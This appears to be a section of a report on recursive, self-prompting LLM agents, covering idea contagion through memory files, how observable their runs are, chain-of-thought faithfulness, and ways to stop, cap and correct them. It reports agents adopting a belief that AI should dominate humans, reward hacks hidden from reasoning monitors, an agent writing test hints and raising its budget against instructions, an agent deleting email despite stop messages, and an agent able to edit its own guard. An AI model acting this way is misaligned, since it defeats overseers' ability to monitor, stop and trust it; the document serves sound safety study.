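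In the main experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One had a system prompt that gave it a belief and the urge to spread it, and it could only send messages to the others. The other five had ordinary instructions. To find prompts that spread well, the researchers had Kimi K2.5 write variations, kept the most contagious ones, and repeated the process.

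An agent counted as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the belief at the end. The file remains after the harness clears the context, so an agent that has written the belief there will read it again in its next session, much as Qwen3-8B kept reading its own wrong count. In a second setting, agents met briefly and then had their contexts wiped, and the ideas survived because they led each agent to write them into its files and pass them on.

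Harmless ideas spread more easily than harmful ones. A group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up the cause of whale welfare, started a project to protect whales' acoustic environment, and recorded it in their memory files. A belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents that ran on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or Qwen 3.5 32B, and some agents abandoned their coding to work for it. It did not spread among agents that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The ideas also spread poorly when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to persuade the rest.

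The experiment warned every agent before wiping its context and gave it one last turn to write in its memory file, which made infection fairly easy to record. It also started with a prompt bred to spread, so it shows that such ideas can spread but not how often they would arise on their own. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but currently limited.

Many of the successful prompts shared a "viral persona", with talk of consciousness and persistence and words such as "resonance", "mirrors" and "echoes". This language closely resembles that of the self-conversations. Models may associate it with ideas that spread, but Kimi K2.5 wrote the variations in the coding experiment, so some of it could be Kimi's style.

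Agents with no task or identity of their own were more susceptible. Audel is often idle, but it has a personality and a long history, which may protect it. The history could also be a risk, because an idea that got into Audel's single stream would stay on file and could turn up in its conversations with the whole team. The best defense in the experiments was a short warning about such ideas in the system prompt, which made agents almost completely immune.

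## What an observer can read of the reasoning

An idea that spreads through agents' memory files at least leaves text that a person can find. Much of what happens in a recursive run also leaves text, because the run splits one long computation into many calls that exchange text. Recursive systems could therefore be easier to observe than a model whose long reasoning is hidden.

### Where the reasoning sits

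When an RLM reads 1,000 customer complaints to find which ones concern the same faulty part, its reasoning is spread over seven places.

| Place | What it might hold |
| --- | --- |
| The root model's text | A plan to sort the complaints by part before counting them |
| The root model's code | A loop that sends each complaint to a sub-call |
| Printed output | The first few answers, cut off at the harness's limit |
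| Stored variables | The full list of 1,000 answers |
| Sub-call prompts | "Which part failed?", followed by one complaint |
| Sub-call answers | "Fan motor" |
| Hidden reasoning | Whatever the root model and each sub-call worked out before writing, if the provider withholds it |

A person who uses the RLM like an ordinary language model gets none of this, only the final answer.

A harness can't save reasoning that it never receives. Codex, for example, gets only a summary and an encrypted block. In the forum thread *Gemini Flash 2.5 Thought Summaries are often rude*, developers who use Google's Gemini complain that they get summaries instead of the raw thoughts, and that the summaries are of little use for debugging. Even Headlong's thought stream may be incomplete, because its entries are text that the model wrote as output, and some models generate hidden reasoning before their output.

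### What common tools save and display

The official RLM library saves no record of a run by default. According to its package page, *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, each result has a field for the full trajectory, but the field stays empty unless the developer adds a logger. The logger records the run's settings, every turn of the root model and every sub-call. It keeps this record in memory, and the developer must use another setting to save it to disk. A separate viewer displays the code and calls from the saved files.

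Headlong and Prime Agent save their histories automatically. Besides the dashboard and the `recap` summaries, Laude provides `shellm-explore`, a program that draws runs as trees. Prime Agent condenses the agent's code by default, but a person can expand it. Its Agents View lists the running and inactive agents. Prime Intellect says a person can go from an agent's chat to the list of its sub-agents, then into a sub-agent's chat, and so on down.

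Researchers can record more than any of these tools display. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, an agent-auditing framework that adds a logging extension to the coding agent Pi. Before each model call, TRACE saves the complete context and the exact request sent to the provider. It also saves every tool call and every change to the agent's memory or workspace files. The agent gets no information about the logging.

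| Tool | What it saves | How a person can read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official RLM library | Nothing by default; settings, turns and sub-calls with a logger | A viewer for the saved files |
| Headlong | The whole trajectory | A dashboard, run trees and model-written summaries |
| Prime Agent | The whole session history | Chats for each agent, with code condensed |
| TRACE | Full contexts, requests, tool calls, memory changes and file changes | Logs for researchers |

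For agents built on other harnesses, developers can add logging. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) mentions that tracing in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, logs each agent decision and tool call. *AgentTrace* (2026) presents a logging framework that attaches to a running agent without changes to its code. The framework sends its records to OpenTelemetry, a common software-monitoring standard.

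### How much of a run is in the root transcript?

Suppose the root model takes 20 turns of 2,000 tokens each, and its code makes 1,000 sub-calls of 3,000 tokens each, counting both prompt and answer.

- Root transcript: 20 × 2,000 = 40,000 tokens
- Sub-calls: 1,000 × 3,000 = 3,000,000 tokens
- Total: 3,040,000 tokens

The root transcript is 40,000 / 3,040,000, or about 1.3% of the text.

That understates the root transcript's value, since the root's code determines what all the sub-calls do. Most of the text in the sub-calls may also be source material. If each sub-call consists of 2,900 tokens of question and complaint and 100 tokens of answer, the 1,000 answers total 100,000 tokens. The root transcript is then 29% of the 140,000 tokens left after setting aside the source material. But checking an answer means going back to the complaint it came from, and an observer can't tell from the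 root transcript which answers need checking.

### The argument that recursion helps observers

The case for recursive systems being easier to observe rests on four premises:

1. Intermediate steps pass between calls as text or code.
2. The harness saves all of that text and code.
3. The text shows what determined the result.
4. Someone can read it in time to act.

### What passes between calls

Separate calls to a model share only what the harness passes between them. In the design with a stack of contexts, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* calls the top context the active frame. An observer with a copy of that frame has all the information available to the model in that call, except what the model learned in training.

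A single long call is harder to follow than a series of recursive calls. When the network produces its 30,000th token, it also uses the activations it computed for earlier tokens, which can contain information that isn't in the text. With recursion, information must be written as text to pass from one call to another, but this doesn't reveal the activations inside a call.

How much an observer learns from the boundaries depends on how finely the root model divides the problem. The hints that Zhang and colleagues wrote for LongCoT-mini require a very fine division, in which the root model does no mathematics itself. It must first use a sub-call to list the problem's steps and their dependencies, then give each step to a separate sub-call. Before using an answer, it must check it, for example by giving the same step to another sub-call in different words. It then copies the value exactly into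 the prompts for the steps that need it. An observer could see, for example, that step 3 produced 84 and that step 7 used it.

But the same hints instruct each sub-call to return "ONLY the final value. No prose, no derivation." If 84 is wrong, the observer can see where the error entered but not how it happened. Bare values are easy for code to store and pass on, but a developer who wants readable runs could also ask for the derivation and keep it in a separate variable, which would use more output tokens.

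When a harness passes encrypted reasoning from one call to the next, as Codex does, only the provider can read that reasoning.

### What the logs leave out

Saving everything takes little storage. At four characters per token, the 3.04 million tokens in the example take up about 12 megabytes, as much as a few photographs. Records are usually missing because nobody turned on the logger or because the log doesn't cover the right things.

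An observer can easily miss stored variables. In a long session they fill the REPL's memory, so Prime Agent starts another agent to delete some. The history still contains the code that created a deleted variable, but running it again may not recreate the variable, because the sub-calls could return different answers. The log therefore needs the original answers, and it should also record which model gave them. TRACE saves both the model name in the request and the name the provider reports, because the same name may not always refer to the same underlying model.

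A log should also connect each result to its causes. The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists links from each action to what led to it among the usual parts of a good log, along with model calls, tool calls and memory changes. An RLM's code can easily lose those links, for example when it joins all the answers into one text for a last sub-call. If the final report then names the wrong part as the cause of a problem, an observer has to search the answers for the source of the mistake. Numbering the answers and asking the last sub-call to cite the numbers would make the search much shorter.

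A log good enough for debugging may not settle a dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) distinguishes observability, which is roughly having traces, from auditability, which is being able to rely on them afterwards. It argues that harm usually comes from a sequence of actions, so the record has to preserve, in order, what the agent retrieved, which rules the framework checked, which person it consulted and where the command ran. One established technique is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from there on. Append-only files like Headlong's don't provide this by themselves, because a program that can write to the file may also be able to change its old lines.

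### Does the text show what determined the result?

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. They have tested for faithfulness in several ways, with mixed results.

In one kind of test, the prompt contains a hint, such as a note that the answer is B. If the hint changes the model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it.

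In another kind of test, Lanham and colleagues edited a model's reasoning, either inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same despite an inserted mistake, the model probably wasn't relying on that part of the text. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that reasoning seemed less faithful in larger and more capable models in these tests, and that models varied widely in how much they relied on it. The paper suggests that a weak model needs to work through part of the problem in text, while a stronger one may not.

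Researchers have also compared the text with what happens inside the network. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found cases where the model was given an answer and made up a plausible derivation for it. Researchers could see this in a map of the model's internal computation but not in the text.

Written reasoning can still be informative despite these results. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites Emmons and colleagues (2025) and Von Arx (2025), who found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. Reasoning the model doesn't need can become what Boppana and colleagues (2026) call performative, meaning the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

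Recursion can make a system's written text a better or worse guide to how it reached its answer. An RLM breaks a hard problem into easier ones, and a model has little need for written reasoning on an easy problem. A sub-call may therefore decide that a complaint concerns the fan motor before it writes its explanation. But the root model often needs the sub-calls' answers. It hasn't read the 1,000 complaints, so its count of fan motor failures has to come from the sub-calls or be a guess.

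#### What the code shows

The REPL runs the code that the root model writes, so the code reliably records what was computed, whatever the model's reasons for writing it. In the run where Qwen3-Coder compared two categories among 3,182 questions, one loop skipped 2,182 of them. An observer couldn't tell this from the final answer, which was correct, but can see it in the code, where the loop stops at 1,000 and a comment above it gives the same number.

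Code is less informative about reasons. In the festival run, GPT-5's code searches for "dinengdeng", but an observer has to guess that the word came from the model's training. The code also doesn't show why a model it calls makes a particular decision. For example, an observer can read the line that sends a complaint to a sub-call, but not the reasons for the judgment that comes back.

A complete record of good work can also mislead an observer about where the answer came from. In the run with 8,515 pairs of users, Qwen3-Coder built its list through sub-calls and code, then typed out a different, wrong answer. Someone who checked only the sub-calls might have approved the result. The harness can catch this by comparing the returned answer with the stored variable.

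#### Changing one thing and running it again

An observer can also test an explanation instead of just reading it. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models consistent with their own statements, describes how. A model receives a prompt *p*, writes reasoning *c* and gives an answer. The tester finds a factor that is decisive according to *c* and changes it to make a new prompt *p*′. If the reasoning was faithful, the model's answer to *p*′ should be the one that *c* implies.

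This is easier with a recursive run, as long as the harness saved the prompts. If a sub-call classifies a complaint as urgent and its stated reason is that the customer smelled smoke, the tester can delete the mention of smoke from its prompt and repeat the sub-call for a fraction of a cent or so. If the answer is still "urgent", smoke wasn't the deciding factor, or at least not the only one. The tester can also change one sub-call's answer and rerun the root model to see whether the final result depends on it. Outputs vary from run to run, so either test needs several repetitions. With a single long chain of thought, the tester would have to edit the middle of the text and regenerate everything after it.

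#### Training can change what the model writes

Training also affects how faithful reasoning is. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Terms related to reward hacking, where a model takes a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the task properly, became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

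If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end. Hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. An observer who read each solution's reasoning would therefore still have found most of the hacks, even though a count of suspicious words would have suggested that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

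Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure, which supports Google's conclusion that the pressure caused the drop. Models trained as RLMs would probably respond to such pressure in a similar way. If a developer penalizes a root model for writing suspicious plans or sub-call prompts, the model may learn to write less suspicious ones without changing its behavior.

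#### Looking past the text

An observer can also read the model's internal states. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) translates these states into representative words at different layers of the network and stages of the reasoning. It finds that faithful and unfaithful reasoning differ in how meaning moves through the layers, not at any single layer. This method requires access to the network, which users of commercial models don't have.

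Another approach is to ignore the reasoning and check what the agent did. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) proposes a system in which private prompts and hidden reasoning can't count as evidence that work is complete. An agent has to produce something observable, such as a file or a certificate. For the complaints, that could be a table that quotes the sentence naming the faulty part in each one. A person can check each sentence without knowing how the model found it.

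Written reasoning is imperfect but often useful. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, one model read another's reasoning to detect reward hacking in programming tasks. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than reading only the actions and outputs. The monitor, GPT-4o, could be used on models including o3-mini, which was stronger than it. Both models are now old, but the result is a good reason to keep written reasoning readable.

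### Reading three million tokens

The example's root transcript takes about two hours to read, assuming three words for every four tokens and a reading speed of 240 words per minute. The full run takes about 158 hours, or four working weeks.

Reading a sample doesn't help much if mistakes are rare. An observer who reads 50 of the 1,000 sub-calls needs almost eight hours. If ten of the 1,000 contain a serious mistake, the sample has only about a 40% chance of including any of them.

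Some runs are shorter. The festival run had only three sub-calls, and anyone could read it quickly. At the other extreme, Qwen3-Coder's comparison of categories had 382 sub-calls in a single turn.

Run viewers help most when the observer already has a question. To check a claim in the final report that 37 complaints concern the fan motor, the observer can easily open those 37 in the tree of calls. The tree is less helpful for finding a problem that nobody suspects, because 1,000 branches look much the same. *Externalization in LLM Agents* lists step counts, token use, error rates and delays among the usual measurements, and these can narrow the search. For example, a sub-call that took ten times as long as the others is a sensible place to start.

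A model can read everything, though. One pass over the example would cost about $30 at $10 per million input tokens, and many copies could read different parts at once. The observer would then look only at what they flagged. But a model that reads one sub-call at a time could miss problems that only appear across sub-calls, such as two that define "faulty" differently, and one that reads summaries instead could miss anything they leave out.

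#### What a summary leaves out

Headlong's `shellm-explore` can have a model write a report on what happened in a run and why. The report saves a lot of time, but its explanation of why things happened is one model's interpretation of another model's text.

In the loop for contradictory witness statements, the code counts a pair only if the sub-call's reply is exactly "yes", so a reply of "Yes." with a period counts as no. A summary might accurately report that the run compared 499,500 pairs and counted 212 contradictions, but omit that the real number could be much higher. An observer would have to read both the code and a few raw replies to discover this. A summarizer that works from the root transcript alone would never see those replies.

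Summaries can also add remarks that weren't in the reasoning. In the Gemini forum thread, users complain about rude remarks in the thought summaries, such as "I feel a bit overqualified", and one says these don't appear in the raw thoughts. These are a few users' impressions of an old model, but an observer who can't see the raw thoughts can't tell whether an odd phrase came from the model or from the summarizer.

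A better report would link each statement to the entries behind it, so that a person could check the important ones. Headlong's trajectory files make this possible because they keep every step.

#### Reading before something happens

How fast an observer needs to read depends on what the agent can do. If an RLM only returns an answer, a person can spend a week checking it before relying on it. A Headlong agent runs each script as soon as the model writes it, so someone watching the dashboard may not read about a deletion until the file is gone. Detailed records then help explain what happened, but they prevent harm only if the harness lets people step in.

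### Compared with one long private chain of thought

Which design shows more depends on the logging and on whether the provider releases the model's reasoning.

| System | What an observer can read |
| --- | --- |
| One call, reasoning withheld | The request, perhaps a summary of the reasoning, and the answer |
| One call, reasoning released | The request, the full chain of thought and the answer |
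| RLM without a logger | The request and the answer |
| RLM with full logging, reasoning withheld | The root model's text and code, and the prompt and answer of every sub-call |
| RLM with full logging, reasoning released | All of that, plus the reasoning inside each call |

An observer can learn considerably more from a fully logged RLM than from one long private chain of thought, even if the provider withholds the reasoning in both cases. The observer can read the code, check individual answers against their sources and repeat single sub-calls. Without logging, the observer learns no more from the RLM than from the private chain, and possibly less, since the provider of a single call may supply a summary.

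The comparison with a readable chain of thought is closer. A 40,000-token chain takes two hours to read and is all in one place. The RLM's record is 76 times as long and scattered over 1,001 contexts, but more of it can be checked piece by piece. An observer can probably follow the argument more easily in the readable chain when the problem fits in one call. For 1,000 complaints, where most of the work is separate judgments, the RLM's saved prompts and answers are more useful if someone checks more than the root transcript.

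## Stopping, limiting and correcting a self-prompting agent

An ordinary agent stops if nobody prompts it again. If Ana asks Codex for a diagram and goes to lunch, Codex draws the diagram and waits for her. If Audel is working on a project of its own, it continues while she is away, because the end of each run schedules the next.

Asking Audel to stop isn't reliable either. Ana's message is just another observation in its thought stream, and Audel has previously chosen not to answer a teammate.

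This is the main argument that self-prompting agents are harder to control, and it partly applies to more conventional agents too. In Prime Agent, a person can set a long-running objective with the `/goal` command. According to Prime Intellect's *prime-agent v0.0.1*, the agent then keeps working until the model itself marks the objective complete. Closing the window doesn't stop the agent, because a background program runs the session.

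People can stop an agent without the model's cooperation. A person can pause or kill the program that calls the model, and the company that serves the model can refuse further calls once spending on the API key (the credential the calls are billed to) reaches a limit.

A person can stop a self-triggered agent, but only if they notice the problem, know which program to stop and can get to the machine. Until then the agent can continue a mistake, whereas an ordinary agent stops when its turn ends. How far the mistake goes therefore depends largely on how fast people react and on which limits apply when they don't.

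### Why "STOP OPENCLAW" didn't stop OpenClaw

Summer Yue's messages failed to stop the agent working in her inbox. According to the AI Incident Database, she reportedly had to terminate it from the Mac mini hosting it. OpenClaw's code suggests why her messages failed.

OpenClaw compares incoming messages with a list of stop phrases, and the harness aborts the run if one matches, regardless of what the model would have done. The undated code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the list once had six entries: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". There was also a `/stop` command. The whole message had to match, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

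Yue typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", none of which was on the old list. If her copy of OpenClaw still used that list, the harness treated all three messages as ordinary conversation, though the single word "stop" would have ended the run.

The code change added her second and third messages to the list, and one of its tests uses "STOP OPENCLAW" in capitals, so the developers probably had her case in mind. The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, includes all three of her messages, but not "stop deleting my email". By default, a message that matches nothing on the list only steers the run, and only when the harness is next about to call the model. In the optional `interrupt` mode, a new message aborts the current run.

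This makes the incident weaker evidence that a model defied its user. It better illustrates the risk of putting the emergency stop in the same channel as the conversation. OpenClaw's web interface has a Stop button that calls the abort function directly, but Yue was typing into a messaging app on her phone.

### Four places to intervene

| Where it acts | Examples | What it can do | What it can't do |
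| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The process | Pausing, killing, restart rules | End the model calls without the model's agreement | Undo earlier actions |
| Resources | Spending caps, call limits, depth limits, timeouts | Limit how long or how widely a loop runs unwatched | Prevent harm that costs little |
| Reach | Containers, credentials, approvals | Block particular actions | Prevent misuse of the access that remains |
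| Text | Messages, edited instructions, edited thoughts | Change what the agent tries to do | Guarantee that the model complies |

### Stopping the process

Each Headlong agent has a command named after it. For an agent called Ada, `ada stop` pauses it and `ada start` resumes it. Laude also provides a "panic button", `headlong-killall`, which stops every Headlong process on the machine. A pause loses little because the trajectory is on disk and the next run can continue from there.

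Killing an agent's process stops it only briefly if another program restarts it. Nous Research describes Hermes agents that run as managed services and restart automatically after a crash and whenever the user logs in. Prime Agent's background program also recovers a crashed session from its saved files. A program that watches for crashes may treat a killed process as a crashed one, so the person has to give the stop command to the program that handles restarts.

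Stopping an agent may leave something running. Prime Intellect's *prime-agent v0.3.0* lists a fix for aborted checks in autonomous mode, which had left whole trees of processes behind. In Hermes, the stop command set a flag for the agent's thread to check, but a hung thread never checks it. Nous Research therefore changed `/stop` to clear the harness's record of the running agent. This unlocks the session so the person can use it again, but doesn't itself end the thread.

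Recursion creates more things to stop. OpenClaw's `/stop` ends the run and any sub-agents it started, and clears queued follow-up messages. Background processes need a separate command, which the documentation tells the user to ask the agent to run, so this step depends on the model. A person could easily miss something like the two endless scripts that the OpenClaw agent Ash left on its owner's server.

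Killing an agent halfway through a job can also cause damage. If the agent has copied half of a database and deleted the originals as it went, someone has to work out where it stopped. Pausing it between runs is safer when there is time to wait.

### Capping money, calls, depth and time

Laude advises anyone who runs Headlong to use a dedicated API key with a spending cap. At Audel's background rate of $1 to $2 an hour, a $50 cap would stop the agent's thinking after 25 to 50 hours, even if nobody was monitoring it. The provider enforces the cap, so an agent that can edit its own code still can't raise it without access to the provider account.

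A spending cap doesn't limit harm very well, though. The command that empties an inbox may take one model call and cost a few cents. A script that is already running doesn't need the key. Headlong can also use a model on the owner's computer, where there may be no key and no bill to cap.

In a recursive system, a cap has to cover the sub-calls too. *feat*, a change to the official RLM library by rawwerks and alexzhang13 with Claude listed as a co-author, added a budget in dollars. The library adds up the cost during the run, passes the remaining budget to each child run, and raises an error when the total exceeds the budget. If a run has a $10 budget and has spent $4, a child can spend at most $6. A harness that starts several children at once would also have to divide the $6 among them, or each could spend all of it.

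DSPy's limit on sub-calls is softer, because the run continues when the model exceeds it. The model gets an error message that encourages it to finish the work in plain Python. One counter covers the whole run, and a batch of three prompts counts as three calls.

The counter also resets with each new run, which makes sense for a program that answers one question and ends. An agent that triggers its own runs also needs a daily limit, because a limit per run doesn't cap the total. An agent that wakes 275 times on an idle day, as in the earlier illustration, could make 50 sub-calls each time, or 13,750 in a day.

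Depth limits are weak by themselves. If every call may make *b* sub-calls and the harness allows *d* levels, the maximum number of sub-calls is

*b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ

If each call makes 100 sub-calls, a depth limit of one permits 100 sub-calls in total, a limit of two permits 10,100, and a limit of three permits 1,010,100. A low depth limit therefore doesn't keep the number of calls small unless the harness also caps the total.

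Timeouts catch runs that hang, but they can't easily distinguish a stuck program from a slow one. Headlong's 30-second limit killed sub-runs that were only thinking. Nous Research dropped a ten-minute limit from the same change to Hermes because it would have killed long tasks that were working properly.

### Limiting what the agent can touch

When Docker is available, Headlong runs the agent's scripts in a container, a closed-off environment on the same machine. The scripts can reach only the folders the user has mounted and the credentials the user has supplied. A separate program on the host, outside the agent's environment, controls which Docker operations the scripts may perform. The isolation is weaker if the agent uses a model server on the host, because the network address that makes this possible also lets the agent's code reach other services on that machine.

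Audel runs on its own virtual machine, without a container. Laude says the possible damage is limited to that machine and the credentials on it, which are a model API key and some chat service tokens. That is a fairly small loss if Audel breaks something, though the chat tokens still let it message the whole team.

Prime Agent has no approval prompts, according to E2B, which offers sandboxes for running agents. It runs the model's code with the permissions of the user who started it, so its safety depends almost entirely on where that user runs it.

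Hermes can ask a person for approval before it runs a command. According to Nous Research's *Security*, the harness compares each command with a list of dangerous patterns, such as recursive deletion. By default, a second model then assesses the risk. It approves safe commands, rejects clearly dangerous ones and passes uncertain ones to the person. If the person doesn't answer within five minutes, the harness refuses the command. In scheduled jobs, when nobody is there to ask, it refuses immediately unless the user has changed the setting.

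Requiring approval for risky commands is a better answer to the argument about default continuation than the ability to kill the process. The agent may keep thinking while everyone is asleep, but it can't run a risky command until someone approves it.

It only works for commands that the harness flags as risky. The patterns in the documentation mostly cover files, disks, databases, services and ways of running scripts. A plain command that moves every email to the trash matches none of them. The user could write a rule to block it, but Nous Research warns that such rules can miss commands run through a script, alias or renamed program. It is safer to give the agent a credential that can read email but not delete it.

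Containers can create a similar gap. Hermes skips approval checks for commands that run in a container, because those commands can't harm the host. They can still harm a mailbox if the container holds its password.

People also tire of approval prompts. Hermes can search a user's past approvals and suggest commands to allow permanently, but it never suggests recursive deletion, even if the user has approved it 100 times.

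### Messages and instructions

The other three kinds of intervention can prevent Audel from finishing a bad project, but explaining what was wrong with it and what to do instead requires text. Most correction therefore has to be done in text.

But agents don't reliably follow instructions. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports an October study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of cases, over thousands of test runs. The rate for any particular agent will depend on its model and tasks, but it would have to be far lower before users could rely on an instruction in a prompt to protect an inbox.

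Asking the agent what went wrong may not help much either. SmarterArticles reports that when Yue asked hers whether it remembered the instruction to wait, it answered, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". But her question had put the instruction back into its context, so the answer is weak evidence of whether the model had the instruction while it was deleting.

A correction written in an agent's standing instructions file lasts longer than one sent in a chat message, but if the agent can edit that file, it can also remove the correction.

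### Editing the agent's thoughts

In the older Headlong project, as Laude describes it, a web page showed the agent's stream of thoughts in a text editor, where a person could rewrite any thought or add a new one. A thought that began with "action:" was a request to use a tool. If the person pressed Option and Enter on it, a separate program chose a tool, ran it and added the result to the stream as an observation. A person could therefore write an action and trigger it without waiting for the model to generate one.

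An edited thought can influence the model more than a message does. The model's earlier thoughts are available to it only as text in its context, so it can use a sentence that Ana writes there as its own premise, rather than as a request it could decline. The model might still check the sentence, as it might check any earlier thought, but in Serval's counting experiment Qwen3-8B continued counting from the altered number. It might have continued from a correct number in the same way.

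Real thoughts are harder to correct than a count, because the agent may already have acted on them. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that Ana approved deleting some old code branches, and she later finds the mistake and corrects the thought.

| Entry | Original stream | After Ana's edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | Ana has approved deleting the old branches. | Ana has not approved deleting the old branches. |
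| 41 | action: delete the old branches | action: delete the old branches |
| 42 | observation: deleted 8 branches | observation: deleted 8 branches |

The agent now has the right belief, but the stream reads as if it knew it had no approval and deleted the branches anyway. Anyone who investigates would conclude that the agent disobeyed, when it had only acted on a false belief.

The edit could also make the agent's later behavior worse. Models tend to continue patterns in their context, and Ana's edit adds a pattern of ignoring her wishes. Sinha and colleagues showed this tendency with wrong answers, not edited thoughts, so the size of the risk here is unknown.

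The mistake, "Ana approved the deletion", might also appear in a later thought, a summary or a memory file. If Ana corrects only entry 40, the context contains two conflicting statements, the situation that Liu's small models handled worst.

The older Headlong recorded whether a user, the agent or the environment had created each thought. This distinguishes thoughts Ana added from the agent's own, but it doesn't show that she changed entry 40, which the agent created. An accurate record of an edit would need the original text, the new text, the editor's name and the time. The model would also need some of this in its context, or it would still treat Ana's words as its own.

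The older project had good reason to allow editing because it began as a tool for people to curate examples of reasoning. An edited thought may be a better example than the original, but unless it is marked as edited, it is false evidence of how the model reasoned.

Headlong's files are currently append-only, so Ana would add a new entry saying that she hadn't approved the deletion. This preserves the original record but leaves the false thought in the context. Because Headlong builds the context separately from the record, a similar harness could keep entry 40 unchanged on disk while showing the model a corrected version, with a note that Ana had corrected it. She could also fork the trajectory at entry 39, before the mistake. The fork would still need an observation that the eight code branches are gone.

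Editing the agent's plan is often simpler. *ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) describes a research agent that writes its steps into a live document. A user can pause the run and change the plan or the code. Editing the plan changes what the agent does next without attributing earlier thoughts to it.

### The guard that was too broad

Audel has also corrected one of the limits that people placed on it. The episode began when Audel accidentally stopped its own service three times, twice during an experiment with a second identity it had created and once while trying to put its recall process into use. Each time, nothing restarted it.

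Laude's team added a guard that blocks Audel from stopping its own service. Two days later, when nobody was talking to it, Audel noticed a test hang while running its test suite. It traced the problem to the guard, which matched any agent's service, not just Audel's, and so also blocked legitimate attempts to stop other agents on the same machine.

Audel narrowed the match to its own service, searched the rest of the code for the same mistake, and committed the change. Laude then merged it into the main version of Headlong.

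Audel made a good repair, fixing the actual fault and keeping the restriction on itself. It also had the access to delete the guard, which would have made the test pass too. Laude built the guard to protect against accidents, and a guard that an agent can edit does that. But it wouldn't stop an agent from removing it, either deliberately or by mistaking it for dead code during a cleanup.

The guard also keeps the agent running rather than protecting people's ability to stop it. It blocks a command from Audel, but people can still stop the service themselves. A small drawback is that an agent that realizes it is causing harm can no longer shut itself down as a last resort.

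Hermes has a similar but firmer guard. The agent can't stop or restart the program it runs in, even if the user approves the command. Nous Research blocks this because a restart could kill the command before it finishes and set off a loop of restarts. The guard also refuses commands that would kill every Python process, since Hermes is one of them, but it lets the agent kill a single process by number. On macOS it deliberately blocks some harmless scheduled jobs too, and the documentation tells users to do that maintenance from a shell outside the agent. Nous Research accepts that the guard is sometimes too broad, whereas the agent in Headlong could make its guard more precise.

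### What human review adds

Audel works in its own fork, or copy, of the Headlong code. Laude has merged more than 50 of its commits into the main version, most of them apparently within a couple of weeks. A person could read the resulting three or four a day if the commits are small. Laude also has a tool that gets several models to review proposed changes, so people aren't the only reviewers.

However, a change doesn't have to be merged to take effect in Audel. When Audel repaired its recall process, memories began to surface in its thoughts that same night, before the merge. Review at the merge protects the main version and everyone who installs it. For review to control Audel too, Laude would have to run Audel only on merged code, from an account that Audel can't change. Audel would then have to wait for a person's review before trying anything new on itself, which would remove much of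 the point of the experiment.

Reading the changes to the main version can catch unwanted ones that raise the test score. In *Show HN*, a developer's account of about 1,000 experiments with self-improving agents, an agent wrote hints for particular test tasks into its harness. Anyone reading the code could see that one function checked whether the task mentioned a certain file and, if so, supplied the date ranges needed for the answer. The agent also raised the model's reasoning budget, although it had been clearly told not to do either of these things.

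The guard needed a different check, because a slightly wrong pattern looks much like a correct one. A reviewer could have Audel try to stop its own service, which should fail, and then another agent's service, which should work. The original guard would have wrongly blocked the second attempt. A careless repair might have allowed the first, and the next time Audel mistakenly tried to stop its own service, it would have gone offline until somebody noticed.
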